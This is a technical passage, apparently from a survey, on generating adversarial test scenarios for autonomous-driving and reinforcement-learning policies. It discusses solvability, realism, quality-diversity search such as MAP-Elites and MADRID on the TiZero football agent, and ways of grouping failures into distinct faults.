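A search that builds on its earlier failures increases the share of failures that are unsolvable. Suppose an evolutionary search makes the same number of variants of every failure, and that all variants of unsolvable scenarios are unsolvable, while variants of solvable ones stay solvable and make the target fail half the time. If 34% of failures are unsolvable in one round, the share rises to 51% in the next and 68% in the one after.

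Testers should therefore report solvability among the failures as well as among all scenarios. Ghazal and colleagues report it among collisions. Their two experiments had almost the same hit rate, but 40% of collisions were classed as avoidable in the first and 80% in the second, so the first produced about 36 avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios and the second about 73. The tested car drove at up to 60 mph in the first experiment and about 48 mph in the second. The rule's stopping distance falls from 57 m to 37 m between those speeds, which probably explains part of the difference.

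### Comparing generators by useful yield

*Useful yield* is the number of distinct, solvable, confirmed failures that a search finds per unit of simulation budget. The table compares two hypothetical generators over 1,000 runs. For simplicity, we assume every failure is distinct and confirmed.

| | Loose generator | Strict generator |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable scenarios | 20% | 1% |
| Target's failure rate on the rest | 15% | 6% |
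| Failures | 320 | 69 |
| Solvable failures | 120 | 59 |
| Useful yield per 1,000 runs, if checking a failure takes 1 run | 91 | 55 |
| Useful yield per 1,000 runs, if checking a failure takes 10 runs | 29 | 35 |

The loose generator finds twice as many solvable failures as the strict one, but the tester has to pick them out from 200 unsolvable ones. The loose generator is clearly better if one run of a reference driver is enough to check whether a failure is solvable, but the strict one is better if each check needs a long search for an escape route. The two are equal when a check takes about six runs.

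Real generators show a similar pattern. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a traffic model that assigns a probability to each of 3,969 possible next moves for an attacking vehicle. From the most probable moves, the attacker picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car, as long as the car can still escape according to a learned estimate of the feasible region, like the one in FREA.

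Cui and colleagues measured the results in two stages. In the first, the tested car replayed its recorded path without reacting, which gave the collision rate. In the second, a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, drove the car, and the share of scenarios it survived gave the solution rate. The last column below multiplies the two rates to roughly estimate the share of scenarios that require a reaction and can be survived by reacting.

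| Moves the attacker may consider | Collision rate | Solution rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most probable | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 20 most probable | 76% | 87% | 66% |
| 50 most probable | 79% | 82% | 65% |
| 100 most probable | 81% | 80% | 64% |
| No feasibility limit | 83% | 53% | 44% |

With only ten moves to choose from, the attacker rarely caused a collision. Without the feasibility limit, it caused the most collisions, but the car could have avoided far fewer of them. Increasing the number of moves from 20 to 50 hardly changed the product, but it tripled the difference between the attacker's speeds and those in recorded traffic.

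In the same comparison, a generator called ADV-BMT had the highest collision rate, 92%, and a solution rate of 32%. FREA had the lowest collision rate, 54%, and a solution rate of 72%. This fits Chen and colleagues' claim that FREA produces many near misses while reducing unavoidable collisions.

Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable, but a planner's failure to avoid them does not prove that. The same planner also drove the car in some of the data used to train SaFeR's feasibility estimate, which may have favoured SaFeR. If the aim is to test Diffusion Planner itself, a high solution rate would mean that the search had found few of its faults, because the planner shows no fault in a scenario it solves. The collision rate does not help here either, because it was measured with a car that could not react.

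### ScenePilot's two signals

ScenePilot, the method from Ruan and colleagues, uses a separate signal for each edge of the band. The feasibility score σ estimates the physical limit, and the risk score Φ estimates where the target starts to fail.

The feasibility score adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas from the company Mobileye. The original formulas allow for a reaction delay and cautious braking. Ruan and colleagues remove the delay and assume the strongest braking they allow, because they want to know when a collision becomes unavoidable. At each step, the program compares the gap between the vehicles with the distance they need, both along the road and across it, and gives credit for sideways movement the car could still make. If x and y are the remaining shortfalls as fractions of the required distances, then

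σ = 1 − √(x² + y²).

Shortfalls of 60% in both directions give a score of 0.15, which counts as feasible, while shortfalls of 80% give an infeasible score of −0.13. The formula is quick to compute, but it does not search for an actual escape route.

The strongest braking allowed for the tested car is 3 m/s², less than half the figure in the stopping example. This makes the failures more convincing, since moderate braking or steering should have been enough to prevent them. But it also makes a negative score weak evidence that a collision was unavoidable, and the search may miss failures that only an emergency stop would prevent.

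A small network learns the risk score from the target's runs. The score reflects how likely a collision is and how soon it would happen. Each 0.1-second step before the collision multiplies the score by 0.95, so a certain collision one second away scores about 0.60 and one three seconds away about 0.21.

Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a benchmark with eight kinds of traffic situation and ten routes for each. The car was driven by three policies, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC, PPO or TD3). ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions in 89% of runs on average. The best earlier method, ChatScene, reached 83%, and six others ranged from 58% to 82%. ScenePilot led ChatScene by 12 percentage points on SAC, the policy it had trained against, and by 7 points on PPO. The two methods were level on TD3.

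On each route, the adversary trained for 3,000 episodes and Ruan and colleagues kept only the ten most dangerous runs, so the 89% is not the hit rate of the search. The three policies also had little information about their surroundings. Each received four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turn, and whether there was a vehicle in front. None of these would reveal a car running a red light from the side, so a collision with that car may be physically avoidable but impossible for the policy to anticipate. A positive σ is therefore not enough to show that a scenario is solvable under the definition used here, which limits a policy to the information it is allowed.

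Stronger driving systems did much better. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's Autopilot and replayed them with seven systems. They did the same with KING, an earlier gradient-based method.

| Driving system | Collisions, ScenePilot | Collisions, KING |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 11% | 9% |
| AIM-BEV, a learned planner that reads the simulator's state | 15% | 0% |
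| TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA BehaviorAgent, which follows rules | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | 57% | 20% |
| SAC | 79% | 60% |
| PPO | 88% | 96% |

The averages, 49% for ScenePilot and 38% for KING, mostly reflect the weaker systems. With 100 scenarios, the two-point difference for Autopilot could easily be due to chance, but the differences for AIM-BEV and TransFuser are less likely to be.

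The low collision rates are also evidence of solvability. Autopilot avoided a collision in 89 of ScenePilot's 100 scenarios, so at least those 89 were survivable if the attacker repeated its movements. For someone testing SAC, this is better evidence than a positive σ. But it doesn't show that Autopilot handled the danger well, because a car that arrives slightly earlier or later may never meet the attacker.

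Ruan and colleagues also tried each signal alone in two of the eight situations.

| Signals used | Collisions, red-light running | Collisions, right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 37% | 12% |
| Feasibility only | 75% | 74% |
| Both | 93% | 91% |

The risk-only version had to keep the risk score below 1, so, like an overly strict filter, it mostly produced scenarios the target could handle. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of each signal, because both single-signal versions maximised a score based on time to collision, whereas the full method's stated objective is the learned risk.

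### Tuning a generator on an expert's results

A constraint such as ScenePilot's acts while the adversary is choosing its moves. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, instead retrain the generator so that it proposes fewer unsolvable scenarios in the first place. Their system, AlignADV, does this in four steps:

1. A model that predicts vehicle movements proposes 32 paths for one vehicle in a recorded scene.
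2. A rule-based expert drives the tested car against each path. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
3. The program pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene and marks the solvable one as preferred. It skips scenes in which every path is solvable. If no path is solvable, it prefers the one that let the expert get further.
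4. *Direct preference optimisation* adjusts the model to make preferred paths more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Let G be the model being tuned, G₀ the original, w the preferred path and l the rejected one. For each pair, the training minimises

−log S( β [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] ),

where S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, compared with the original. The setting β, here 0.05, controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original.

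The expert's limitations affect the generator. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so it can solve scenarios that an ordinary driver could not. It brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it steers only to follow its lane, so the tuning discourages scenarios that require a swerve. In scenes where every path is unsolvable, the preference for more progress may train the generator to delay the crash without making it avoidable.

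Tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These figures are consistent with a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes. The total seems to include the scenes used for tuning, so the generator may perform worse on new scenes.

The percentages also cover every proposed path, whereas an attack uses only the path most likely to cause a collision. Before tuning, the 606 unsolvable paths could have affected anywhere from 19 scenes to all 480. After tuning, the remaining 20 could affect at most 20 scenes, or 4%. That is an improvement, but if the generator chose the unsolvable path in all 20, a target that failed in 8% of the other scenes would still have about a third of its failures in unsolvable scenes.

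### Did the scenarios stay difficult?

The preferences don't reward difficulty. The program picks the preferred path at random from the solvable ones, so it can pick a harmless one. To check whether this made the scenarios easier, Mei and colleagues measured the smallest time to collision in each. The average fell only slightly, from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds, and they conclude that the scenarios remained as challenging as before.

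The stable average time to collision suggests that the generator did not become much less aggressive overall. But it is weak evidence about the scenarios that replaced the unsolvable ones. The number of unsolvable paths fell by 586, or 3.8% of the total, so even if the time to collision had risen by one second in each of those cases, the average would have risen by only 0.04 seconds.

Time to collision is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. A car closing on a slower vehicle at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.16 m is 0.58 seconds from a collision, and so is a car closing at 15 m/s with a gap of 8.7 m. The first car needs to brake at only 1.7 m/s², while the second would need 12.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

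The braking needed to escape, or the longest reaction time that still allows an escape, would be a better measure of difficulty. The most direct check is to run one fixed policy on the solvable scenarios from the generator before and after tuning. If the policy's failure rate drops from 8% to 3%, tuning has made more scenarios solvable but has also made the solvable ones easier.

### Realism as a second constraint

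A solvable scenario can be useless if nothing like it happens on real roads. A car that weaves across three lanes may be easy to avoid, but few drivers will meet one. A realistic scenario can also be unsolvable, as when a distracted driver runs into the back of a queue. The search therefore needs separate limits on solvability and realism.

SaFeR limits realism by excluding all but the most probable moves. This controls each move but not the whole sequence, which may be very unlikely even if every move in it is fairly common. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use a penalty on the whole path. They guide a diffusion model of traffic towards collisions by minimising, in simplified form,

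E[C] + λ · KL(p_guided ‖ p_normal),

where C is low for dangerous traffic and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guided traffic departs from normal traffic. A larger λ keeps the traffic closer to normal. The method pushes only a few vehicles towards a collision, chosen because they are often close to conflict with others, and leaves the rest to drive almost normally.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with five others on the nuScenes recordings. A higher realism score means that the vehicles' movements are closer to real ones.

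| Generator | Collision rate | Realism | Runs with a vehicle off the road | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 4.1 m/s |
| DiffScene | 31% | 0.73 | 0.4% | 26.1 m/s |
| Safe-Sim, extended to several attackers | 37% | 0.74 | 0.3% | 17.6 m/s |
| CCDiff | 40% | 0.70 | 4.1% | 33.1 m/s |
| STRIVE | 51% | 0.61 | 3.3% | 7.0 m/s |
| Guo and colleagues | 60% | 0.74 | 0.1% | 4.7 m/s |

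CTG produced the most realistic traffic but almost no collisions, while STRIVE produced many collisions but the least realistic traffic. Guo and colleagues' method had the highest collision rate and the second-highest realism score, so a better search can find more collisions without giving up realism.

The method still needed guidance towards both physically plausible, lawful driving and collisions. In a separate test, guidance towards plausible, lawful driving produced collisions in 4% of runs, and guidance towards collisions alone produced them in 88%. With both, collisions occurred in 51% of runs, and the share of runs with a vehicle off the road fell from 1.4% to 0.1%.

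None of these measures indicates whether the target could have avoided the collision. At one setting, 29% of runs with a lane-following planner involved an impact from behind, the kind of collision for which Rempe and colleagues least often found an escape route. The 60% may therefore include many unsolvable cases.

Guo and colleagues also interpret the high impact speeds of other generators as a sign of unrealistic traffic. Their own results on nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, weaken that interpretation. Their method produced an impact speed of 21.8 m/s there, with a realism score of 0.90. It caused collisions in 79% of runs, compared with 57% for Safe-Sim. Both percentages are multiples of 1/14, which suggests the sample was small.

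Recorded traffic is a useful comparison because it is realistic and the human driver usually got through it safely. *SEAL* (Francis, Stoler and colleagues, 2024) tested four trained driving policies on recorded scenes and on scenes from three generators, including its own. In SEAL's generator, the attacker starts on a path chosen to bring it near the target or force the target to change course. Shortly before the expected collision, it switches to a policy that reacts to the target using manoeuvres learned from simulated drivers. The realism distance in the table is zero when the attacker behaves exactly like the recorded vehicle.

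| Scenes | Average success rate of the four policies | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 50% | 0.04 |
| Hard recorded scenes | 27% | 0.05 |
| GOOSE | 39% | 0.33 |
| CAT | 33% | 0.14 |
| SEAL | 32% | 0.09 |

SEAL's scenarios were more realistic than CAT's and about equally difficult, while GOOSE's were easier and less realistic. The policies failed most often in the hard recorded scenes, although replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of them. Much of the extra difficulty was in staying on the road. The policies drove off it in about 35% of the hard recorded scenes and 27% of SEAL's, though they collided slightly less often in the recorded scenes.

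These policies were weak, since they failed in half of the ordinary scenes. A stronger target might pass nearly all the recordings and need generated scenarios to reveal its faults. The hardest recorded scenes are still a sensible place to start, because most of them come with a solution.

### When to keep unsolvable scenarios

A car that cannot avoid a collision can still make it less severe. In the stopping example, no driver can brake in time for an obstacle at 25 m, but the impact speed is 8.7 m/s after an instant reaction, 14.3 m/s after a half-second reaction and 20 m/s without braking. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the instant reaction leaves 19% of the energy of the unbraked impact, and the half-second reaction leaves 51%. In a pass/fail test, all three count as failures, and a solvability filter discards the scenario.

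For these scenarios, the tester can score how much faster the target hits the obstacle than the best driver would. The score for the half-second reaction is 14.3 − 8.7 = 5.6 m/s. This score is a form of regret, with impact speed in place of return.

Counting collisions alone can also make a dangerous policy look safe. When Guo and colleagues tested three driving policies, the partly learned policy, BITS, collided in 26% of runs, half as often as the two simpler policies. But its average speed difference at impact was 19.7 m/s, compared with about 2 m/s for the others.

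Unsolvable scenarios can also show where a system should not operate. Suppose a car's sensors detect obstacles 50 m away, it reacts in half a second, and a wet road limits its braking to 3 m/s². To stop in time, its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/6 ≤ 50,

which gives a maximum of about 16 m/s, or 57 km/h. Above that speed, no change to the braking policy would prevent every collision with a stationary obstacle. The manufacturer would have to lower the car's speed in the wet, fit sensors with a longer range, or keep the car off such roads. Engineers call the conditions in which an automated system may drive its *operational design domain*, and finding the edge of that domain requires scenarios on both sides.

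Finally, the tester can check the filter by running a slower, more thorough search on a random sample of rejected scenarios. If the search solves 30 of 200, at least 15% of the sampled rejections were mistakes. The tester should run the target on those 30, because a filter that is too strict tends to reject the hardest solvable scenarios, where the target is most likely to fail.

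## Finding many kinds of failure instead of one

A search may find hundreds of failures that are all solvable and realistic but nearly identical. An optimiser spends most of its runs close to the best scenarios it has found, and an agent that fails in one scenario usually fails in similar ones for the same reason.

Suppose the simulated car has two faults. It brakes too late for pedestrians who step out from behind a van, which gives scores of up to 0.9, and it misjudges cyclists who turn across its path, which gives scores of up to 0.7. An evolutionary search keeps the ten highest-scoring scenarios in each round. Once it has ten pedestrian scenarios that score above 0.7, it discards every cyclist scenario from then on. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes this collapse towards one best individual as typical of ordinary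 evolutionary methods.

A developer who counts failures can then draw the wrong conclusion. Say a search finds 400 failures in one version of the car, all involving the van, and 60 in the next version, involving vans, cyclists and wet roads. The count has fallen by 85%, but the developer now has three problems to fix instead of one. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) argue that testers should look for varied and informative faults instead of as many failures as possible. A *failure* here is one bad run, and a *fault* is its underlying cause, which may produce thousands of failures. *CAFD* (2026), which tests image classifiers, uses the same distinction and calls comparisons based on failure rates highly misleading.

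### MAP-Elites

*Quality-diversity* algorithms search for a collection of solutions that score well and differ from one another. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts scenarios into the cells of a grid and compares each scenario only with others in the same cell.

For the pedestrian crossing, one axis of the grid could be the car's starting speed and the other the moment when the pedestrian steps out. With ten bands on each axis, the grid has 100 cells. The search goes as follows:

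1. The program runs the target through some random scenarios and places each one in the cell that matches its speed and step-out time.
2. It picks a scenario at random from the filled cells.
3. It copies this scenario and changes the copy slightly, for example by adding 3 km/h to the speed and moving the van by half a metre. This is the *mutation*.
4. It runs the target through the new scenario and works out the score and the matching cell.
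5. If the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the new scenario takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The random choice in step 2 prevents the collapse, because a scenario with a score of 0.2 is as likely to be copied next as one with a score of 0.9. A mutation can also move a scenario into a neighbouring cell, so a good scenario for one speed can lead to a good one for another. The final grid, or *archive*, holds at most one scenario per cell. Some of these may not be failures, since a cell keeps its best scenario even if the target handles it well.

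The axes can also describe what the target does, such as how hard it brakes, but then the program can place a scenario in a cell only after running it. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches for varied terrain where walking robots fail, and lists earlier searches for failures in a cooking video game, robot arms and driving.

### MADRID and the football team

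Samvelyan and colleagues' method, MADRID, combines MAP-Elites with an estimate of regret. They used it to search for failures in TiZero, a learned team for an 11-a-side football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had beaten earlier learned teams by a wide margin.

A scenario is a list of 42 numbers giving the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The archive groups scenarios by which of 160 equal areas of the pitch the ball starts in. Another axis lists 51 reference policies: 48 checkpoints from TiZero's own training and three scripted bots (easy, medium and hard). The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells, each holding the scenario in which TiZero does worst compared with that cell's reference policy.

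Each run ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. A team gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. The program plays the reference against TiZero four times and TiZero against itself four times from the same positions. The estimated regret is the reference's average result minus TiZero's, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

For a worked example of one replacement, suppose the 160 cells form 16 columns and 10 rows. Coordinates run from −0.9 to 0.9 along the pitch and from −0.4 to 0.4 across it. The program picks a scenario with the ball at (0.50, 0.05), in column 13 and row 6. MADRID mutates a scenario by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every coordinate. The ball moves to (0.58, 0.02), which is in column 14 and row 6, and the players move too. The results are:

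| Repetition | Reference against TiZero | TiZero against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. If the scenario in column 14 and row 6 has a regret of 0.75, the new scenario replaces it. The parent keeps its own cell. If the new scenario's regret were 0.5, the program would discard it, even if the parent's regret were only 0.25.

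Samvelyan and colleagues used a variant called CMA-ME, which adapts the mutations as the search proceeds, and compared it with two baselines. The random baseline drew new positions every time and kept no archive. The targeted baseline also drew positions at random, but stored the best scenario for each cell.

The random baseline found almost nothing. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than every reference from ordinary random positions. This comparison favors MADRID, whose average covers only the best scenario in each cell. The targeted baseline, a fairer comparison, nearly matched MADRID early on but then fell behind, which suggests that mutating scenarios already found became more valuable as the search continued.

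In about 90% of MADRID's final scenarios, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of runs, and most of the other runs ended without a goal. Later checkpoints exposed larger regrets than earlier ones, and the scripted bots did about as well as mid-training checkpoints. One scenario had an estimated regret of 1.75, which is possible only if the reference policy scored in at least three of its four runs and TiZero, playing itself, conceded in at least three.

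A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one V100 graphics processor, although Samvelyan and colleagues call the method fast. They describe three runs for each of the 51 references. If these runs were all separate, the main search took about 1,300 GPU-days.

### What TiZero did wrong

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-regret scenarios and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policy kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored. In other scenarios, TiZero's players shot into their own net without pressure from an opponent.

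TiZero also struggled against slow-moving opponents. Its players always sprint, and they defend mainly by blocking an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one scenario, a player controlled by the reference walked past three defenders and scored.

Other mistakes included shooting from narrow angles, hesitating in front of goal, and running back and forth with the ball for no apparent reason. In some scenarios, most of the team ran back to defend, leaving one attacker alone with the ball near the opponents' goal. Average regret over the whole pitch would not have shown any of these mistakes.

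Some of the 11 descriptions may stem from the same fault. TiZero missed easy chances because its players shot while sprinting, whereas the references slowed down first. Always sprinting could explain both these misses and the weak defending against slow opponents.

### Limits of the grid

People choose the axes by hand, and their choice affects which failures the archive keeps. The ball's position separates attack from defence, but an offside pass and a narrow-angle shot can start with the ball in the same place. If the shot has a regret of 1.25 and the pass has 1, the archive keeps only the shot. A fault that appears all over the pitch, such as constant sprinting, could fill dozens of cells. The number of filled cells can therefore be higher or lower than the number of faults.

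*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies choosing the score, success condition and axes as the main difficulty in designing this kind of search. Its method samples many possible definitions instead of relying on an expert to choose one.

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with novelty search, MDPFuzz and random testing in three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker crossing obstacles, a spacecraft landing on a pad, and a taxi moving around a grid. *Novelty search* looks only for behaviour unlike any already found, regardless of score. MDPFuzz mutates earlier scenarios and favours unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method had 5,000 runs, and the table shows how many more failing scenarios each of the others found than random testing.

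| Method | Walker | Spacecraft | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | Up to +206% | Up to +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | Up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | About the same | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. With other pairs of axes for the walker, its advantage fell to as little as 11.5%. Novelty search was much more sensitive to the choice of axes, finding from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

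The spacecraft results show that a grid can make failures look more diverse than they are. The grid's axes were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, but the final states of its failed runs were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the landscape, in which case many cells would contain the same crash.

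A separate weakness is that MADRID estimates each scenario's regret from only four repetitions. Suppose the reference and TiZero are equally good in some scenario, each scoring in 30% of runs and conceding in 30%. The true regret is zero, but the estimate will be 1 or more about 5% of the time. If the search tries 30 such scenarios in one cell, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets an estimate that high. The overestimated scenario then keeps its place, because MAP-Elites does not retest it, and it can block scenarios with a real regret of 0.75. The tester can reduce this problem with little extra computation by giving extra runs only to scenarios that are about to enter the archive.

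The videos are stronger evidence of particular mistakes than the regret estimates are, because an own goal is a mistake however lucky the reference was. They do not show how often TiZero makes each mistake. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also applies the archive idea to prompts for language models.

### Rewarding the adversary for curiosity

A grid suits scenarios that the tester can describe with a few features. For a learned adversary that acts at every step, the tester can instead add a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues do this for driving with a method called VCAT. It builds on the work of Gong and colleagues, using a network that estimates the frozen target's future reward from each state.

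VCAT measures unfamiliarity by *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random parameters, and another learns to reproduce its output. If φ(s) is the hidden layer of the reward-estimating network in state s, f the fixed network and g the learning one, the bonus is

r_new(s) = ‖g(φ(s)) − f(φ(s))‖².

The learning network copies the fixed network well in states it has seen often, so the bonus there is small. In a new state, their outputs differ and the bonus is large. As the adversary repeats the same crash, the bonus for it shrinks, which gives the adversary a reason to try something else.

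Cai and colleagues tested a single attacking vehicle in three junction scenarios. The table gives the crash rate of the target car.

| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn at signals | Left turn at signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.6% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| With the reward estimate | 22.2% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| With the reward estimate and curiosity | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |

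The reward estimate alone barely changed the crash rate, but adding curiosity raised it sharply. Curiosity may have helped mostly by leading the adversary to its first collision, since it received its main reward only when it caused one. The higher crash rate therefore doesn't show that the crashes were varied.

The evidence that VCAT finds more varied failures is weaker. Cai and colleagues plotted the target's actions on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, and VCAT's points covered a wider area. Distances between far-apart points on such maps are unreliable, so the area covered is a poor measure of how many faults the adversary found. An odd swerve by the attacker may also produce an unfamiliar state without revealing anything new about the target. The tester should save failures throughout training, because the final adversary may produce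 only a few of the kinds it found earlier.

### Grouping failures after the search

A tester can also let the search produce near-copies and group them afterwards. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) worked in two stages, reducing about 200 unique failures for each of two driving policies to about 12 groups.

Humeniuk and colleagues first removed duplicate failures by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each collision. Two failures counted as the same if these 24 numbers were close enough. They set the threshold for closeness using about 100 examples that people had sorted by hand into similar and distinct cases.

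They then turned each remaining failure into a sequence of event codes, such as 6 for the attacker cutting in, 7 for the attacker braking in the same lane, 999 for the collision and 0 for a step where nothing notable happened. The distance between two failures was the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The program linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and used the Leiden algorithm to find tightly connected groups.

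This distance can give too much weight to timing:

- Failure A: 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999
- Failure B: 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999
- Failure C: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999

In A and B, the attacker cuts in and then brakes, but in B it cuts in one step earlier. In C, it never cuts in. The distance from A to B is 2 and from A to C is 1, so the method treats A as more similar to C than to B. Deleting the zeros and repeated codes before the comparison would make A and B identical.

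The number of groups also depends on the grouping settings. Humeniuk and colleagues chose the number of neighbours to match a hand-labelled set with seven groups. The Leiden algorithm puts every failure in some group, which saves people from inspecting outliers but can hide a rare fault inside a large group. A larger collection of failures may split into more groups even if it contains no new faults. To compare two search methods, a tester should therefore pool their failures, group them once, and count how many groups each method reached.

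### Explaining a failure before searching further

Grouping crashes by events or positions can put crashes with different causes together. SPHINX, a method by Do and colleagues, is meant to identify the cause first. It diagnoses a weakness using evidence from inside the driving policy, then generates scenarios to test it.

SPHINX scores each camera frame by combining three measurements: the share of visual evidence outside the regions that matter for driving, the uncertainty in the policy's choice of steering, throttle and brake, and how much these controls changed since the previous frame. It then merges nearby high-scoring frames into short windows. A vision-language model labels the behaviour in each window as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes what went wrong.

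In one crash, another car approached on the wrong side of the road. The tested car kept its steering almost straight and its throttle slightly open until the last selected frame, when it braked fully but too late. SPHINX split the failure into four problems:

- The car did not slow down as it approached the junction.
- It paid attention to the road surface and buildings instead of the oncoming car.
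- It did not commit early to one direction.
- It did not treat the oncoming car as a reason to take evasive action.

A search that recorded only "head-on collision" would not suggest any of these. But the four problems may overlap, since a car that does not recognise a threat will not slow down or swerve to avoid it.

Do and colleagues checked the visual evidence on a sequence of 13 frames. Hiding the regions that SPHINX had marked as important changed the steering, while hiding the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged. This supports the claim that the policy used those regions, at least in that sequence. The check did not test whether the language model's explanation of the crash was correct.

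They also retrained four driving networks on the generated scenarios. Average success on a shared set of difficult scenarios rose from 22–37% to 86–93% with SPHINX, compared with 58–70% with LLM-Attacker and 42–54% with ChatScene. Those two generators do not diagnose the policy first, but the comparison did not include a version of SPHINX without the diagnosis, so other differences, such as its filters, may account for part of SPHINX's advantage.

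SPHINX needs access to the policy's hidden layers. A tester with only black-box access can still apply the same principle by changing one feature of a failed scenario at a time and noting which changes prevent the failure.

### Counting faults and testing for a shared cause

The most direct evidence on whether groups of failures correspond to faults comes from image classifiers. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups misclassified images by their visual features, true labels and predicted labels. One network had 9,270 errors in 85 groups, while another, trained on different images, had fewer errors (2,880) but more groups (187).

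The same study tested whether the images in a group shared a cause. It retrained the network on the original data plus 85% of the images in one group, then measured accuracy on the remaining 15% and on all the other groups. The original network had misclassified all of these images. Across the ten largest groups for each of two networks, average accuracy rose to 67% and 69% on the held-out images, but to only 28% and 30% on the other groups.

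*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the check on 12 groups from four datasets. Accuracy was 56–99% on held-out images from the same group and 12–42% on other groups. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that each group represents a unique fault, because an average over all the other groups could hide one group that improved by 80% because it had the same cause. *GIST* (2023) notes that one failing input may involve several faults, so perfectly separate groups are unlikely.

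A tester can adapt this check to policies by retraining a copy of the target, leaving the original unchanged, and reporting the effect on each group of failures separately. Suppose a search has found three groups of driving failures, and the tester holds back some scenarios from each. The hypothetical results below show the share of held-back failures that the retrained copy avoids.

| Extra training scenarios for the copy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
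|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Group A | 80% | 74% | 13% |
| Group B | 71% | 82% | 10% |
| Group C | 12% | 11% | 77% |

Training on either A or B fixes most of the failures in the other, so the two groups probably share a fault, and the tester should count two faults instead of three. The row for ordinary driving shows how many failures disappear with any further training. The tester should also check that the copy has not just learned to drive slowly everywhere, which could fix A and B even if their causes are different.

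Changing the suspected cause directly takes fewer resources and doesn't require retraining. For TiZero, a tester could block the sprint action in scenarios with slow opponents and in scenarios with missed shots. If both kinds of failure disappear, and blocking some other action doesn't have the same effect, constant sprinting is the likely cause of both. If only the missed shots disappear, the defensive failures against slow opponents probably have another cause.

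A report should give the number of failures, the number of groups, and the number of faults left after these checks. These counts exclude faults the search has not reached. If the failures come from independent random runs, the share that are alone in their group is a rough estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. If 4 of 200 failures are alone in their groups, the estimate is 2%. This formula does not apply to an archive from MAP-Elites, which keeps unusual scenarios and discards near-copies.

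## Confirming failures, estimating how often they occur, and reading a search that finds none

Some of the failures that a search returns are only bad luck. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in every one of 10,000 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario ten times. The chance of seven or fewer successes in any one scenario is 1.15%, so this will happen in about 115 scenarios. The observed success rate in those scenarios will average about 69%, although they are no harder than the rest.

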